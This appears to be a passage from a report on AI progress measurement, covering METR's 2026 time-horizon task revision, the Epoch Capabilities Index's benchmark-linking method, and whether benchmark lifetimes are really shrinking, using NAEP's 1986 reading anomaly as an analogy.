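Educational testers learned in the 1980s that a link through shared tasks can also fail. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students to track what they know. In its 1986 reading results, 9- and 17-year-olds seemed to have fallen far behind students of the same ages in 1984, while 13-year-olds had improved slightly. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. That left NAEP's changes to the assessment itself, but the researchers couldn't estimate their effect from the existing data. NAEP delayed the results and collected more evidence in 1988.

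*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) was the follow-up study. According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), it concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, and that students were back at the 1984 level by 1988. The large drop probably appeared because NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) also attributes part of the drop to the order and context of the questions. Some of the drop remained unexplained, and NAEP again decided not to report the 1986 results.

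The 1990 study's advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended using new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

The case matters for linking because the 1984 and 1986 tests shared questions. Linking tests through shared tasks relies on the difficulty of those tasks staying the same, so anything that makes them harder looks like a loss of ability. For an AI system, a task's context includes the prompt, tools and time limit, so changing any of these changes the measure even if the task's wording stays the same.

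A task's difficulty can also change even if the task stays the same. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, cites a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because students knew more science. An AI task similarly becomes easier when its solution leaks into training data.

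After the anomaly, NAEP split into two programmes. The long-term trend assessment kept the same booklets and procedures, while the main assessment could be updated to follow changes in teaching. But a test that stays the same becomes outdated. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, notes that the first mathematics objectives, published in 1970, included slide-rule computation for 17-year-olds. The two programmes' trend lines also differ slightly over the years they both cover, because they measure somewhat different things.

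When NAEP updated its trend assessment in 2003–04, it ran the old and new procedures in parallel and reported both sets of results on the existing scale. The two sets differed by just a few points.

Education Week (1988) quoted a commentator on the NAEP anomaly who wanted enough confidence in the results to "believe even a surprising change." Readers of an AI series need the same confidence if it ever shows a sudden acceleration. If earlier jumps turned out to come from revisions, people will have good reason to doubt a real one.

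### METR's January 2026 revision

METR's revision of its task suite changed the measure substantially but kept considerable overlap with the old version. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, as METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Of the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human time estimate and 13 got both. The 102 unchanged tasks make up 60% of the old suite and 45% of the new one. METR also re-estimated 14 models, so the two versions share systems as well as tasks.

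Time horizons on the old and new suites are both measured in minutes of human work, but they can be joined without adjustment only if new tasks of a given length are as hard for AI as old ones of the same length. METR thinks the difficulty probably differs slightly, because it updated its pool of tasks without rigid selection criteria.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
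|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks. The new line since 2019 uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both lines start from the same three points. Those points are years earlier than the rest and strongly influence the slope.

The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% on the new suite. If the horizons carried over for the three older models were lowered by as much, growth from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 would be 13.8 to 14.4 doublings instead of 13.2, and the doubling time would be 4 to 8% shorter. The true drop is probably smaller for GPT-2, because its horizon depends on tasks that take a few seconds, and all 73 new tasks came from HCAST, not from the set of very short tasks.

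For models since 2023, where nothing is carried over, two endpoints show most of what happened.

| | Old suite | New suite | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +0.15 |
| Growth between them | 5.7 doublings | 6.5 doublings | +0.8 |

Over the same 986 days, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one, which gives doubling times of 172 and 151 days. Progress since 2023 looks faster on the new suite mainly because the revision lowered the horizon of GPT-4, the starting point. That accounts for about four-fifths of the difference, and the newer model accounts for the other fifth.

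METR switched its testing software at the same time, but that doesn't explain the steeper line. It ran this version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, so the fall from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes must come from the tasks or from chance. For Opus 4.5, the new software alone lowered the horizon from 289 minutes to 270, and the new tasks then raised it to 320. The change of tasks therefore added nearly 0.9 doublings to the gap between the two models, and the change of software removed 0.1.

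METR's fitted lines differ more than the two endpoints do, partly because the estimates for the models in between also changed. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old suite to 214 on the new one, a larger change than for any other recent model. This makes the trend steeper up to August 2025 and flatter afterward. Growth from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 is 1.1 doublings on the old suite and 0.6 on the new one. The revision can therefore support both the claim that progress since 2023 was faster than METR had thought and the claim that progress in late 2025 was slower.

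The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 lies within the old estimate's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR calls this a weak test because the interval allows for a new choice of tasks, while the two suites share many tasks. METR has published the data for both suites, so an analyst could separate the effect of the new tasks by calculating the horizon of every model tested on both suites using only the 102 unchanged tasks.

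METR considers the new suite an improvement, but the doubling times of 165 and 131 days are two estimates for the same period, made with different task suites. Readers who compare a doubling time published in 2025 with one published in 2026 may mistake a change in the tasks for a change in the pace of AI progress.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

METR could rerun models on a suite it controls. Epoch AI instead links dozens of benchmarks, many of which other people wrote and ran. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which models the score of system $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

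$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the system's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A steep slope means that the benchmark's questions are of similar difficulty, so scores go from low to high over a narrow range of ability. The fit estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values. It doesn't use release dates, so an upward trend in the results doesn't come from an assumption that newer systems are better.

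The paper's data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Overlap between benchmarks makes up for the missing scores. If many systems took the same two benchmarks and nearly all did worse on one, that one must be harder. Any system that took only one of them can then go on the same scale. Epoch excludes models with few scores because they connect benchmarks poorly.

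#### A chain of three mathematics benchmarks

Epoch AI's published scores on three math benchmarks show how such a chain works. GSM8K consists of school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME of competition problems for strong high-school students, and FrontierMath of research-level problems. In Epoch's table, no model has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so the two have to be linked through OTIS Mock AIME. Only five models have scores on both OTIS Mock AIME and GSM8K.

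| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 90% | 1% | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 3% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82% | 4% | 4.7 |

If all slopes were 1, the last column would be the difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks. The values for the five models differ by more than 2 units because all five models are near the top of one test and the bottom of the other. Because of rounding alone, a score of 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which is a range of 1.1 units.

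The link from OTIS Mock AIME to FrontierMath is better supported. Nine entries in the table, some of them the same model at different settings, have an OTIS score and a FrontierMath score of at least 10%. Their scores imply a difference in difficulty of between 2.7 and 3.9 units.

Llama 2 13B scored 34% on GSM8K, and GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME. If Gemini 1.5 Flash is the only system connecting the two tests, GPT-5 is 7.3 units ahead. If the March 2023 version of GPT-4 connects them instead, GPT-5 is 9.6 units ahead. The choice of connecting system can therefore change the distance between an early model and a recent one by almost a third.

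The real index is less fragile, since it has many other benchmarks in the middle range and estimates the slopes too. It also compares scores rather than log-odds, so mistaking a score of 1% for 4% has little effect on the fit. But for the same reason, scores near the floor do little to determine the scale. The Rosetta Stone paper warns that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most systems still score close to zero on them.

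#### Why published values can change

Overlap fixes relative positions only. As with the chess ratings, adding a constant to everything changes no predictions, and neither does doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. The paper therefore fixes one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. In the published index, Epoch instead fixes two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

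$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20\,\frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

The paper's estimates for these models are 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit of ability corresponds to about 24 points.

The formula is one reason a model's published score can change without a retest. If new benchmark results raise GPT-5's estimated ability from 2.65 to 2.75 and change nothing else, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition. A later model with an ability of 3.0 drops from 158 to 155, and every slope measured in points shrinks by about 11%. Ratios between slopes stay the same, so a claim that the pace of progress has doubled doesn't depend on the choice of anchors.

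Scores also change because Epoch AI estimates system abilities and benchmark difficulties jointly. If new systems do unexpectedly badly on an old benchmark, its estimated difficulty rises, and so do the estimated abilities of earlier systems that did well on it. Epoch says these shifts are usually slight, but anyone who copies scores from the website at different times is mixing versions of the scale. Saving a dated copy of the whole table avoids this.

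#### Sensitivity to the choice of benchmarks

Refitting the model 100 times with random sets of benchmarks left out gave a frontier growth rate between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis. A single benchmark is therefore unlikely to produce the trend. This test can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share, such as their emphasis on mathematics and reasoning. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42.

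They also tested whether developers' tuning for well-known benchmarks inflates the index. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report than on those they don't. The difference equals about two and a half months of progress and was not statistically significant.

One limit of Epoch's index is that it uses whole-benchmark scores instead of individual answers. If Epoch entered the two halves of one benchmark separately, that benchmark would count twice without adding any new information. An index with five similar mathematics tests and one test of office work therefore leans towards mathematics, even though nobody chose that weighting.

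### Simulated accelerations

The Rosetta Stone paper also used artificial data, in which the true trend was known, to test whether its method would detect a sudden acceleration in progress. In a typical setup, about 600 models appear over ten years. Their ability grows steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, while the difficulty of 30 benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers estimated abilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with one bend to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope was sufficiently steeper after the bend.

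With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise affected detection time most, and raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection also took longer when only a quarter of the models sped up.

However, the method often raised false alarms. In artificial data without any acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. At the average rate, if 20 of every 100 periods contain a real doubling and the method catches all of them, it will also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so only about 40% of its alarms will be right. Epoch AI's summary of the work presents the method as a possible early warning and doesn't mention false alarms. The paper itself treats an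 alarm as a reason to investigate.

The method probably works less well on real data. The artificial scores come from the same S-shaped formula that the method fits, and the models take benchmarks at random. In reality, developers choose which results to publish, and new benchmarks tend to test whatever systems have just become good at. These error rates matter for interpreting the near-doubling of the slope that the paper finds in real data from April 2024.

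### Is there only one ability?

The method assumes that a single number can describe a system. If systems have different strengths, the link between two tests depends on which systems took both. The Rosetta Stone paper found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves identifying where photographs were taken. If only Claude models had taken both an older image benchmark and a newer coding one, the coding test would look too easy, and the index would underrate later systems that took only the coding test.

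Epoch AI supports the assumption with correlations between benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

Epoch warns that release dates inflate these figures, because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Two tests can be highly correlated overall even when their scores are unrelated among models from the same year. For example, if average scores on both tests rise by 10 points a year for five years, and each test's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points within each year, the correlation across all the models is 0.89.

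In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove this effect. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. For 19 models and five benchmarks, one combination accounted for 90% of the variation. After Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's time trend, the figure fell to 77%. In studies of human intelligence, the equivalent figure is typically 40 to 60%.

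Krakauer also argues that this general factor has weakened as developers specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from April to September 2024. Each figure comes from only seven models. Some of the fall could come from differences in release dates, which Krakauer dismisses as an explanation because the models within a period are only months apart. The earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, and scores were rising by 9 to 34 points a year, so the earlier models had twice as long to spread out along a common trend.

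Krakauer gives a figure of 64% for the reasoning models released after September 2024, but it is based on four models and four benchmarks, too few for a significance test. No second factor passed such a test in any period. The evidence supports a strong general factor up to 2024 but does not show how strong it is now.

Another version of the index measures four abilities instead of one, corresponding roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts missing scores much better than the single-ability version. It also places groups of people on the same scale as models. People find many abstract puzzles easy and specialist science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single axis can rank both correctly.

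The extra axes need more data than exist. The table behind the four-axis version is only 6% full, and repeated fits produced different axes until its developers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. The second assumption is reasonable for filling gaps, but it builds part of the upward trend into the result. Epoch's own index avoids this. The single ability is a usable summary for a chart of overall progress, but it is less reliable for comparing AI developers with different strengths, or for measuring a trend over a period when the mix of benchmarks moved from knowledge to coding.

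### A procedure for replacing a test

Kolen thought two designs for NAEP most promising. In one, a single assessment has overlapping versions whenever something changes. In the other, a separate trend test changes only a little at a time. AI evaluators can use either more easily than schools can, because a model can take both versions of a test without remembering the first. A curator who has to change a suite can go through these steps:

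1. **Plan the overlap.** Keep a block of tasks unchanged, from the easiest to the hardest, and leave their prompts, tools and time limits alone. Pick shared systems from several developers and several years. They should score well away from 0% and 100% on both versions.
2. **Rerun the shared systems** on the complete old and new suites before developers retire them. If the testing software has to change too, run the old tasks on both kinds of software first, so that the two effects stay separate.
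3. **Check the shared tasks one by one.** If a task has become much easier compared with the others, as the acid rain question did, leave it out of the link and look for a leaked solution.
4. **Report both versions** for the period they share, with the growth rate on each. Wait until the new tasks have been through two rounds of testing before basing a long-run claim on them.
5. **Splice the series last.** Convert old-only results with the shared systems closest to them in ability, since the conversion may differ along the scale. In METR's revision, GPT-4's two versions lost about half of their horizon on average while GPT-5 gained 55%, so one factor for all models would be wrong. A chart could show GPT-3.5 both at its old value and at half of it, mark the join, and give the doubling time for each.

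## Measuring how long benchmarks last

Harder tasks cost more to build, so it matters how long a new benchmark stays useful. Many researchers say that AI systems now exhaust benchmarks faster than they used to. Most of the evidence for this comes from a few widely copied charts.

### The charts behind the claim

The best-known chart comes from *Dynabench* (2021), in which Kiela and colleagues introduced a platform for benchmarks that change as models improve. They wrote that models used to take decades to pass human performance on a benchmark and now routinely did so within a few years. Kiela and three co-authors updated the chart in 2023, in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*. They rescale each score $X$ as

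$$\frac{X-H}{|B-H|}$$

where $H$ is the human score and $B$ is the best baseline in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every curve therefore starts at −1 and reaches zero when a system matches people. The scaling affects how steep a curve looks but not the date on which it reaches zero.

Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* is the version people usually share. It covers 12 benchmarks, from MNIST (handwritten digits) to GSM8K, and its data stop in 2023. METR used it in its post on time horizons, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* still cited it in 2026 as showing an "ever increasing pace of saturation".

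*The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* gives the usual reading, that newer benchmarks last less time. It contrasts more than 20 years for MNIST and Switchboard, a speech recognition test, with one to two years for the language tests GLUE and SQuAD 2.0. This large difference depends on very few old benchmarks, and someone picking famous benchmarks in 2021 was more likely to remember a 1990s test that had lasted than one researchers had solved in a year. The 2023 update also doesn't show a steady acceleration. After researchers quickly solved GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE, designers built much harder tests, and Contextual AI describes the curves that followed as slightly less steep.

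The other common chart is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It plots the best model's score each year on 11 benchmarks, including ImageNet, MMLU and SWE-bench Verified, as a percentage of the human baseline. The report claims that tests meant to last for years are "saturated in months", but a chart with one point per year can't show lifetimes in months. The same chapter later says that harder tests often stay useful for "only a few years". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) also says that the cycle has shrunk to months, but gives no lifetimes.

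### Choosing the end point

A benchmark's lifetime depends heavily on what counts as its end. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, came out in late 2023. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that GPQA was extremely hard for AI in early 2024 and saturated barely a year later. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argues in the organization's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that models didn't really saturate it until winter 2025, two years after its release. If an analyst applied the looser standard to new benchmarks and the stricter one to old ones, lifetimes would seem to halve.

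The gap is even larger for SuperGLUE, released in 2019. Contextual AI says it saturated in less than a year, while CodeSOTA's *Saturated & Legacy Benchmarks* dates its effective retirement to late 2022.

Other analysts use a fixed score. Krakauer counts a benchmark as saturated above 90%, while Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, use 80%. A fixed score gives a single date, when a system first passes it, whereas saturation in the sense of Akhtar and colleagues can reverse when a new model pulls ahead. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that their kind of saturation also depends on which models are compared. For measuring lifetimes, a good end point is the date when the best score first passes a set share of the benchmark's realistic ceiling.

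### Why recent benchmarks look short-lived

Even with a consistent end point, a list of exhausted benchmarks will make recent ones look short-lived. Suppose every benchmark is equally likely to last 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 years, whatever its launch year. At the end of 2026, an analyst collects all the exhausted ones and averages their lifetimes by launch year.

| Launched at the start of | Years observed | Share exhausted so far | Average completed lifetime | Share exhausted within two years |
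|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 100% | 3.5 years | 33% |
| 2023 | 4 | 67% | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2025 | 2 | 33% | 1.5 years | 33% |

The average completed lifetime falls from 3.5 years to 1.5, although nothing about the benchmarks has changed. A benchmark from 2025 that will last five years can't be on the list yet. This is truncation, because the longer-lasting recent benchmarks are missing from the sample entirely.

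The last column gives the fair comparison. It shows the share of all benchmarks launched in a given year, including those still in use, that models exhausted within a period that every launch-year group has completed. If that share rose from a third to a half, models really would be exhausting benchmarks faster.

Truncation doesn't explain the contrast between MNIST and GLUE. MNIST was still unsolved two years after its launch, so the two benchmarks differ even when compared over the same length of time after launch. But truncation could produce an apparent decline in lifespan from a few years to a few months among benchmarks launched since about 2020, which is the part of the claim that matters most for judging recent progress.

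### Including benchmarks still in use

A two-year window ignores what happened to older benchmarks after their second year. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses all of the information. At each age $t_i$ at which some benchmark was exhausted, let $n_i$ be the number that were in use and under observation just before that age, and $d_i$ the number exhausted at it. The estimated share that lasts beyond age $t$ is

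$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here is an invented example with 12 benchmarks, of which seven are exhausted and five are still in use.

| Age in years | Observed up to this age | Exhausted at this age | Still in use, but no older than this | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 75% × 6/8 = 56% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 56% × 3/4 = 42% |
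| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 42% × 1/2 = 21% |

One benchmark is a year old and still in use. It counts in the first row and then drops out, because nobody knows yet whether it will last to age two. Its lifetime is censored, like the unfinished human attempts in METR's timings. The seven exhausted benchmarks lasted 2 years on average, but the estimated median lifetime for all 12 is 3 years, the age at which the last column first falls below 50%. The final figure of 21% is very uncertain because only two benchmarks were old enough to contribute to the last step.

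AI researchers already use this method for other purposes. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to the number of steps before an agent ends an episode by making a claim, and treats agents that haven't done so by step 20 as censored. It also reports the area under the survival curve up to a fixed limit. In the benchmark example, that area is 2.7, so the average benchmark stays in use for 2.7 of its first four years. To test for a trend, an analyst would draw a separate curve for each group of launch years and compare the curves only at ages that every group has reached.

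### A growing supply of new benchmarks

Grouping benchmarks by the year models exhausted them, instead of by launch year, creates a different problem. Suppose again that lifetimes of 1 to 6 years are equally likely. Researchers launch 100 benchmarks a year until 2019, and then launches double every year. The average age of newly exhausted benchmarks falls from 3.5 years in 2020 to 2.6 in 2022 and 1.9 in 2025, even though the distribution of lifetimes hasn't changed.

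Lifetimes haven't changed in this example either. Most of the benchmarks that models exhaust in 2025 are young because most existing benchmarks are young, just as the people who die in a growing population are younger on average. The average age at exhaustion stops falling once the growth rate has been steady for six years, so it would keep falling only if growth kept speeding up or lifetimes became shorter. If the number of benchmarks grew by 50% a year instead of 100%, the average would settle at 2.4 years.

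The supply of benchmarks has grown in bursts. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, found that the creation of language benchmarks accelerated strongly between 2015 and 2018 and slowed in 2020. Deveci and Ataman found that the number of benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use for most kinds of reasoning rose markedly after 2023. Either burst alone would probably have lowered the age of newly exhausted benchmarks during that period.

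### Abandoned benchmarks and harder starting points

Many benchmarks fall out of use before any system masters them. Suppose 100 benchmarks are launched in one year, and two years later models have mastered 30, researchers have abandoned 30, and 40 are still in use. The share mastered within two years is 30% if abandonment counts as a separate outcome, and 60% if it counts as mastery. Leaving out the abandoned benchmarks gives 30 of 70, or 43%.

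The Kaplan–Meier method can treat abandoned benchmarks as censored, but only if they were no closer to exhaustion than the others. That is doubtful, since Deveci and Ataman found that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. A benchmark whose last published score was 78% would never be recorded as reaching the 80% threshold, although later models might easily reach it. Evaluators could settle many such cases by running models from successive years on the abandoned benchmark and recording the release date of the first one to reach 80%.

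A benchmark's lifetime also depends on how hard it is at launch. El Filali and Bedar cite Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, as saying that a benchmark is already dead if the top model scores 80% at launch. They recommend a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. If the log-odds of the best score rise by 1.5 a year and a benchmark is exhausted at 90%, a benchmark with a best score of 40% at launch lasts 1.7 years, and one with a best score of 5% lasts 3.4 years.

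If designers switched from the easier start to the harder one and lifetimes stayed at 1.7 years, models would be improving on these tests twice as fast. A constant lifetime can therefore hide an acceleration, and a shorter one can simply mean that designers underestimated current models. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) lists starting scores as different as 6% for MATH and 44% for SVAMP, two mathematics benchmarks from 2021, so comparisons of lifetimes should account for the starting score.

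Slow development also shortens a benchmark's useful life. In MirrorCode, models rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI designed it to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. Burnham suggests releasing a few hard tasks early to see whether the rest are worth building. An analyst who counts lifetimes from the release date misses the time lost during development, which probably matters more for large, expensive benchmarks.

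### Whether anyone has tested the claim

No published study appears to have compared benchmarks from different launch years by the share exhausted within a fixed time of launch, or to have plotted survival curves for them. The claim that benchmarks are being exhausted faster over time has therefore not been tested with a method that corrects for truncation.

Ott and colleagues studied 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from the website Papers With Code. For each year, they classed each benchmark as new, as having a new record, as having no new record, or as "disbanded", meaning it had no later results. The number of disbanded benchmarks was highest in 2021, but they acknowledge that this is probably partly because of where their data end, since a benchmark whose next result came after that point looks the same as an abandoned one. They concluded that many benchmarks quickly approach saturation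 or stagnation, especially in recent years.

The data from Ott and colleagues would need a lot of work before anyone could estimate benchmark lifetimes from them. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates, and the website had captured roughly a third of record-setting results, so models would seem to reach many thresholds late or never. Most benchmarks also lacked a reliable ceiling. Ott and colleagues measured each gain relative to the final record in the data, which makes a benchmark stuck at 60% look as complete as one at 99%. When they grouped progress curves by shape, they included only those with at least five records over at least a year, which excludes any benchmark that models exhausted within months.

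Deveci and Ataman have newer data on 52 benchmarks that the three large developers used. At least one developer's models had scored above 80% on 27 of them. Of the 25 still unsolved, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024, which they take as a sign of rapid saturation. But unsolved benchmarks will usually be recent even if lifetimes never change, because models have had less time to solve recent benchmarks. They also write that models had surpassed nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025. But ten of the unsolved benchmarks were released before then, so the share solved was at most 73% (27 of 37). The data suggest that benchmark lifetimes are often short, but don't show whether they are getting shorter.

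Smaller datasets have similar gaps. Akhtar and colleagues recorded saturation at one point in time, but not when it began, and called for continuous leaderboard data. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) compared ratings of how long benchmarks should last with how their scores had changed. It used only benchmarks at least a year old, and too few of these had high ratings to draw a conclusion.

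A proper test would start from lists of benchmarks compiled when they launched, before anyone knew which would become famous. For each benchmark, an analyst would record the starting score, the realistic ceiling, and the date when a model first passed the threshold, or the date of the last check if none had. The analyst would need about 140 benchmarks in each launch group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 33% to 50% in the share exhausted within two years.

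## Testing the main trend claims after correction

No known error is large enough to explain the growth in time horizons since 2019. METR put GPT-2's horizon at 2 seconds, and Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models of November 2026 at up to 27 hours. That is a 49,000-fold increase, or 15.6 doublings.

Suppose several errors all lengthened the latest horizon and none affected GPT-2's. Unusually clear long tasks might inflate it 3.6-fold, noise in the task lengths 1.6-fold and a change of task suite 1.7-fold, or about tenfold combined. If GPT-2's horizon was also three seconds instead of two, the true growth would still be more than 3,000-fold. The total error would have to be 5,000-fold for the true growth to be only tenfold.

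These figures describe the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, not capability itself, which has no agreed unit.

Large errors in the level also have a relatively small effect on forecasts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post accompanying the original paper, notes that a tenfold error would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about two years. Tenfold is 3.3 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling the change would be one year.

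### Does the method guarantee an exponential?

The growth would be less impressive if METR's method produced an exponential regardless of how the models performed. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that it nearly does. The post argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the trend. To test this, the post recalculates the horizons from each model's overall accuracy, using the same slope for every model, and gets the same straight line on a logarithmic chart.

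METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length. They range from one second to 30 hours, which is 16.7 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon adds about 6 percentage points to a model's overall score. A commenter on the post gives scores of 66% for o3 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. That 9-point gap should correspond to 1.5 doublings, and METR's horizon estimates of 94 and 289 minutes are 1.6 doublings apart. The post is therefore right that on this suite the horizon adds little information beyond overall accuracy.

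But this relationship connects the horizon to the score, not to the date. The horizon grows exponentially over time only if scores rise at a steady rate, and the method doesn't guarantee that. Suppose an invented suite has 11 tasks that last 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 minutes, and every model has a slope of 1. We can compare two invented histories, one in which the true horizon doubles each year and one in which it grows by 8 minutes a year.

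| Year | Score, steady doubling | Fitted horizon | Score, steady minutes | Fitted horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 8 minutes | 33% | 8 minutes |
| 1 | 41% | 16 minutes | 41% | 16 minutes |
| 2 | 50% | 32 minutes | 46% | 24 minutes |
| 3 | 59% | 64 minutes | 50% | 32 minutes |
| 4 | 67% | 128 minutes | 53% | 40 minutes |

Both histories use the same logistic fit and log-spaced tasks, but only the first gives an exponential trend. On a logarithmic chart, the second curve flattens until its last step is a third of a doubling. The line would be flat if the models had stopped improving.

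Nguyen and Fithian make the same point about the real data. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth is an empirical result. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, attributes this growth to models' raw scores rising at a roughly constant rate on tasks with log-spaced lengths. Kwa adds that METR deliberately built the suite to cover a wide range of lengths, and that the empirical work mainly showed that success follows a logistic curve in the time tasks take humans.

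Fitting other curves gives a similar trend. The METR researcher replaced the logistic with a straight line in the logarithm of task length, and the horizons still grew exponentially, though some of the fits were very bad. Another commenter estimated the success rate at each length using only tasks of similar length, which widened the confidence intervals but gave a similar overall trend. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* uses isotonic regression, which in this setting assumes only that success never increases with task length. It finds a doubling time of roughly four months for 18 recent models.

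The post also suggested that the very short tasks might explain the close relationship between length and success. A commenter removed them and refitted the line. Average success fell by 7.6 points per doubling of length, compared with 7.2 before, but the share of variation that length explained ($R^2$) dropped from 0.83 to 0.51. A drop is expected when the range of lengths narrows, because differences between tasks of the same length then make up more of the variation. The relationship holds among longer tasks too, but length predicts success on any one of them less reliably.

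Another part of the post's argument still holds. Most of the tasks between one and four hours were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems, and AI developers were training heavily for that kind of work. Scores on this suite could therefore rise steadily while other abilities improved more slowly.

### A doubling every seven months up to 2025

METR's original doubling time of 207 days has held up well. ErnestScribbler found changes of less than 10% after allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths. METR also saw similar but noisier trends when it divided the tasks by length, source and messiness.

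However, four of METR's estimates on the original suite divide the period up to late 2025 into three stretches, and the pace differed greatly between them.

| Period | Change in horizon | Doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 (February 2019 to March 2023) | 2 seconds to 5.4 minutes | 7.3 | 203 days |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o (to May 2024) | 5.4 to 9.2 minutes | 0.8 | about 550 days |
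| GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 (to November 2025) | 9.2 to 289 minutes | 5.0 | 113 days |

The figures depend on which models mark the boundaries. GPT-4o's horizon was only 6.0 minutes when measured with METR's newer testing software, and using that value would make growth even slower in the middle stretch and faster in the last one.

A doubling time of seven months is a sound average for 2019 to early 2025, but it underpredicted later growth. Extending it from the one-hour horizon of March 2025 gives about 8 hours by November 2026, less than a third of the 27 hours METR found.

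### The speed-up from 2024

A break that an analyst sees in a chart may be due to chance, and a flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI therefore tested how well different curves predicted later results not used to fit them, using four measures of capability.

| Measure | What it covers | First forecasts use data up to | Evidence of acceleration |
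|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Strong |
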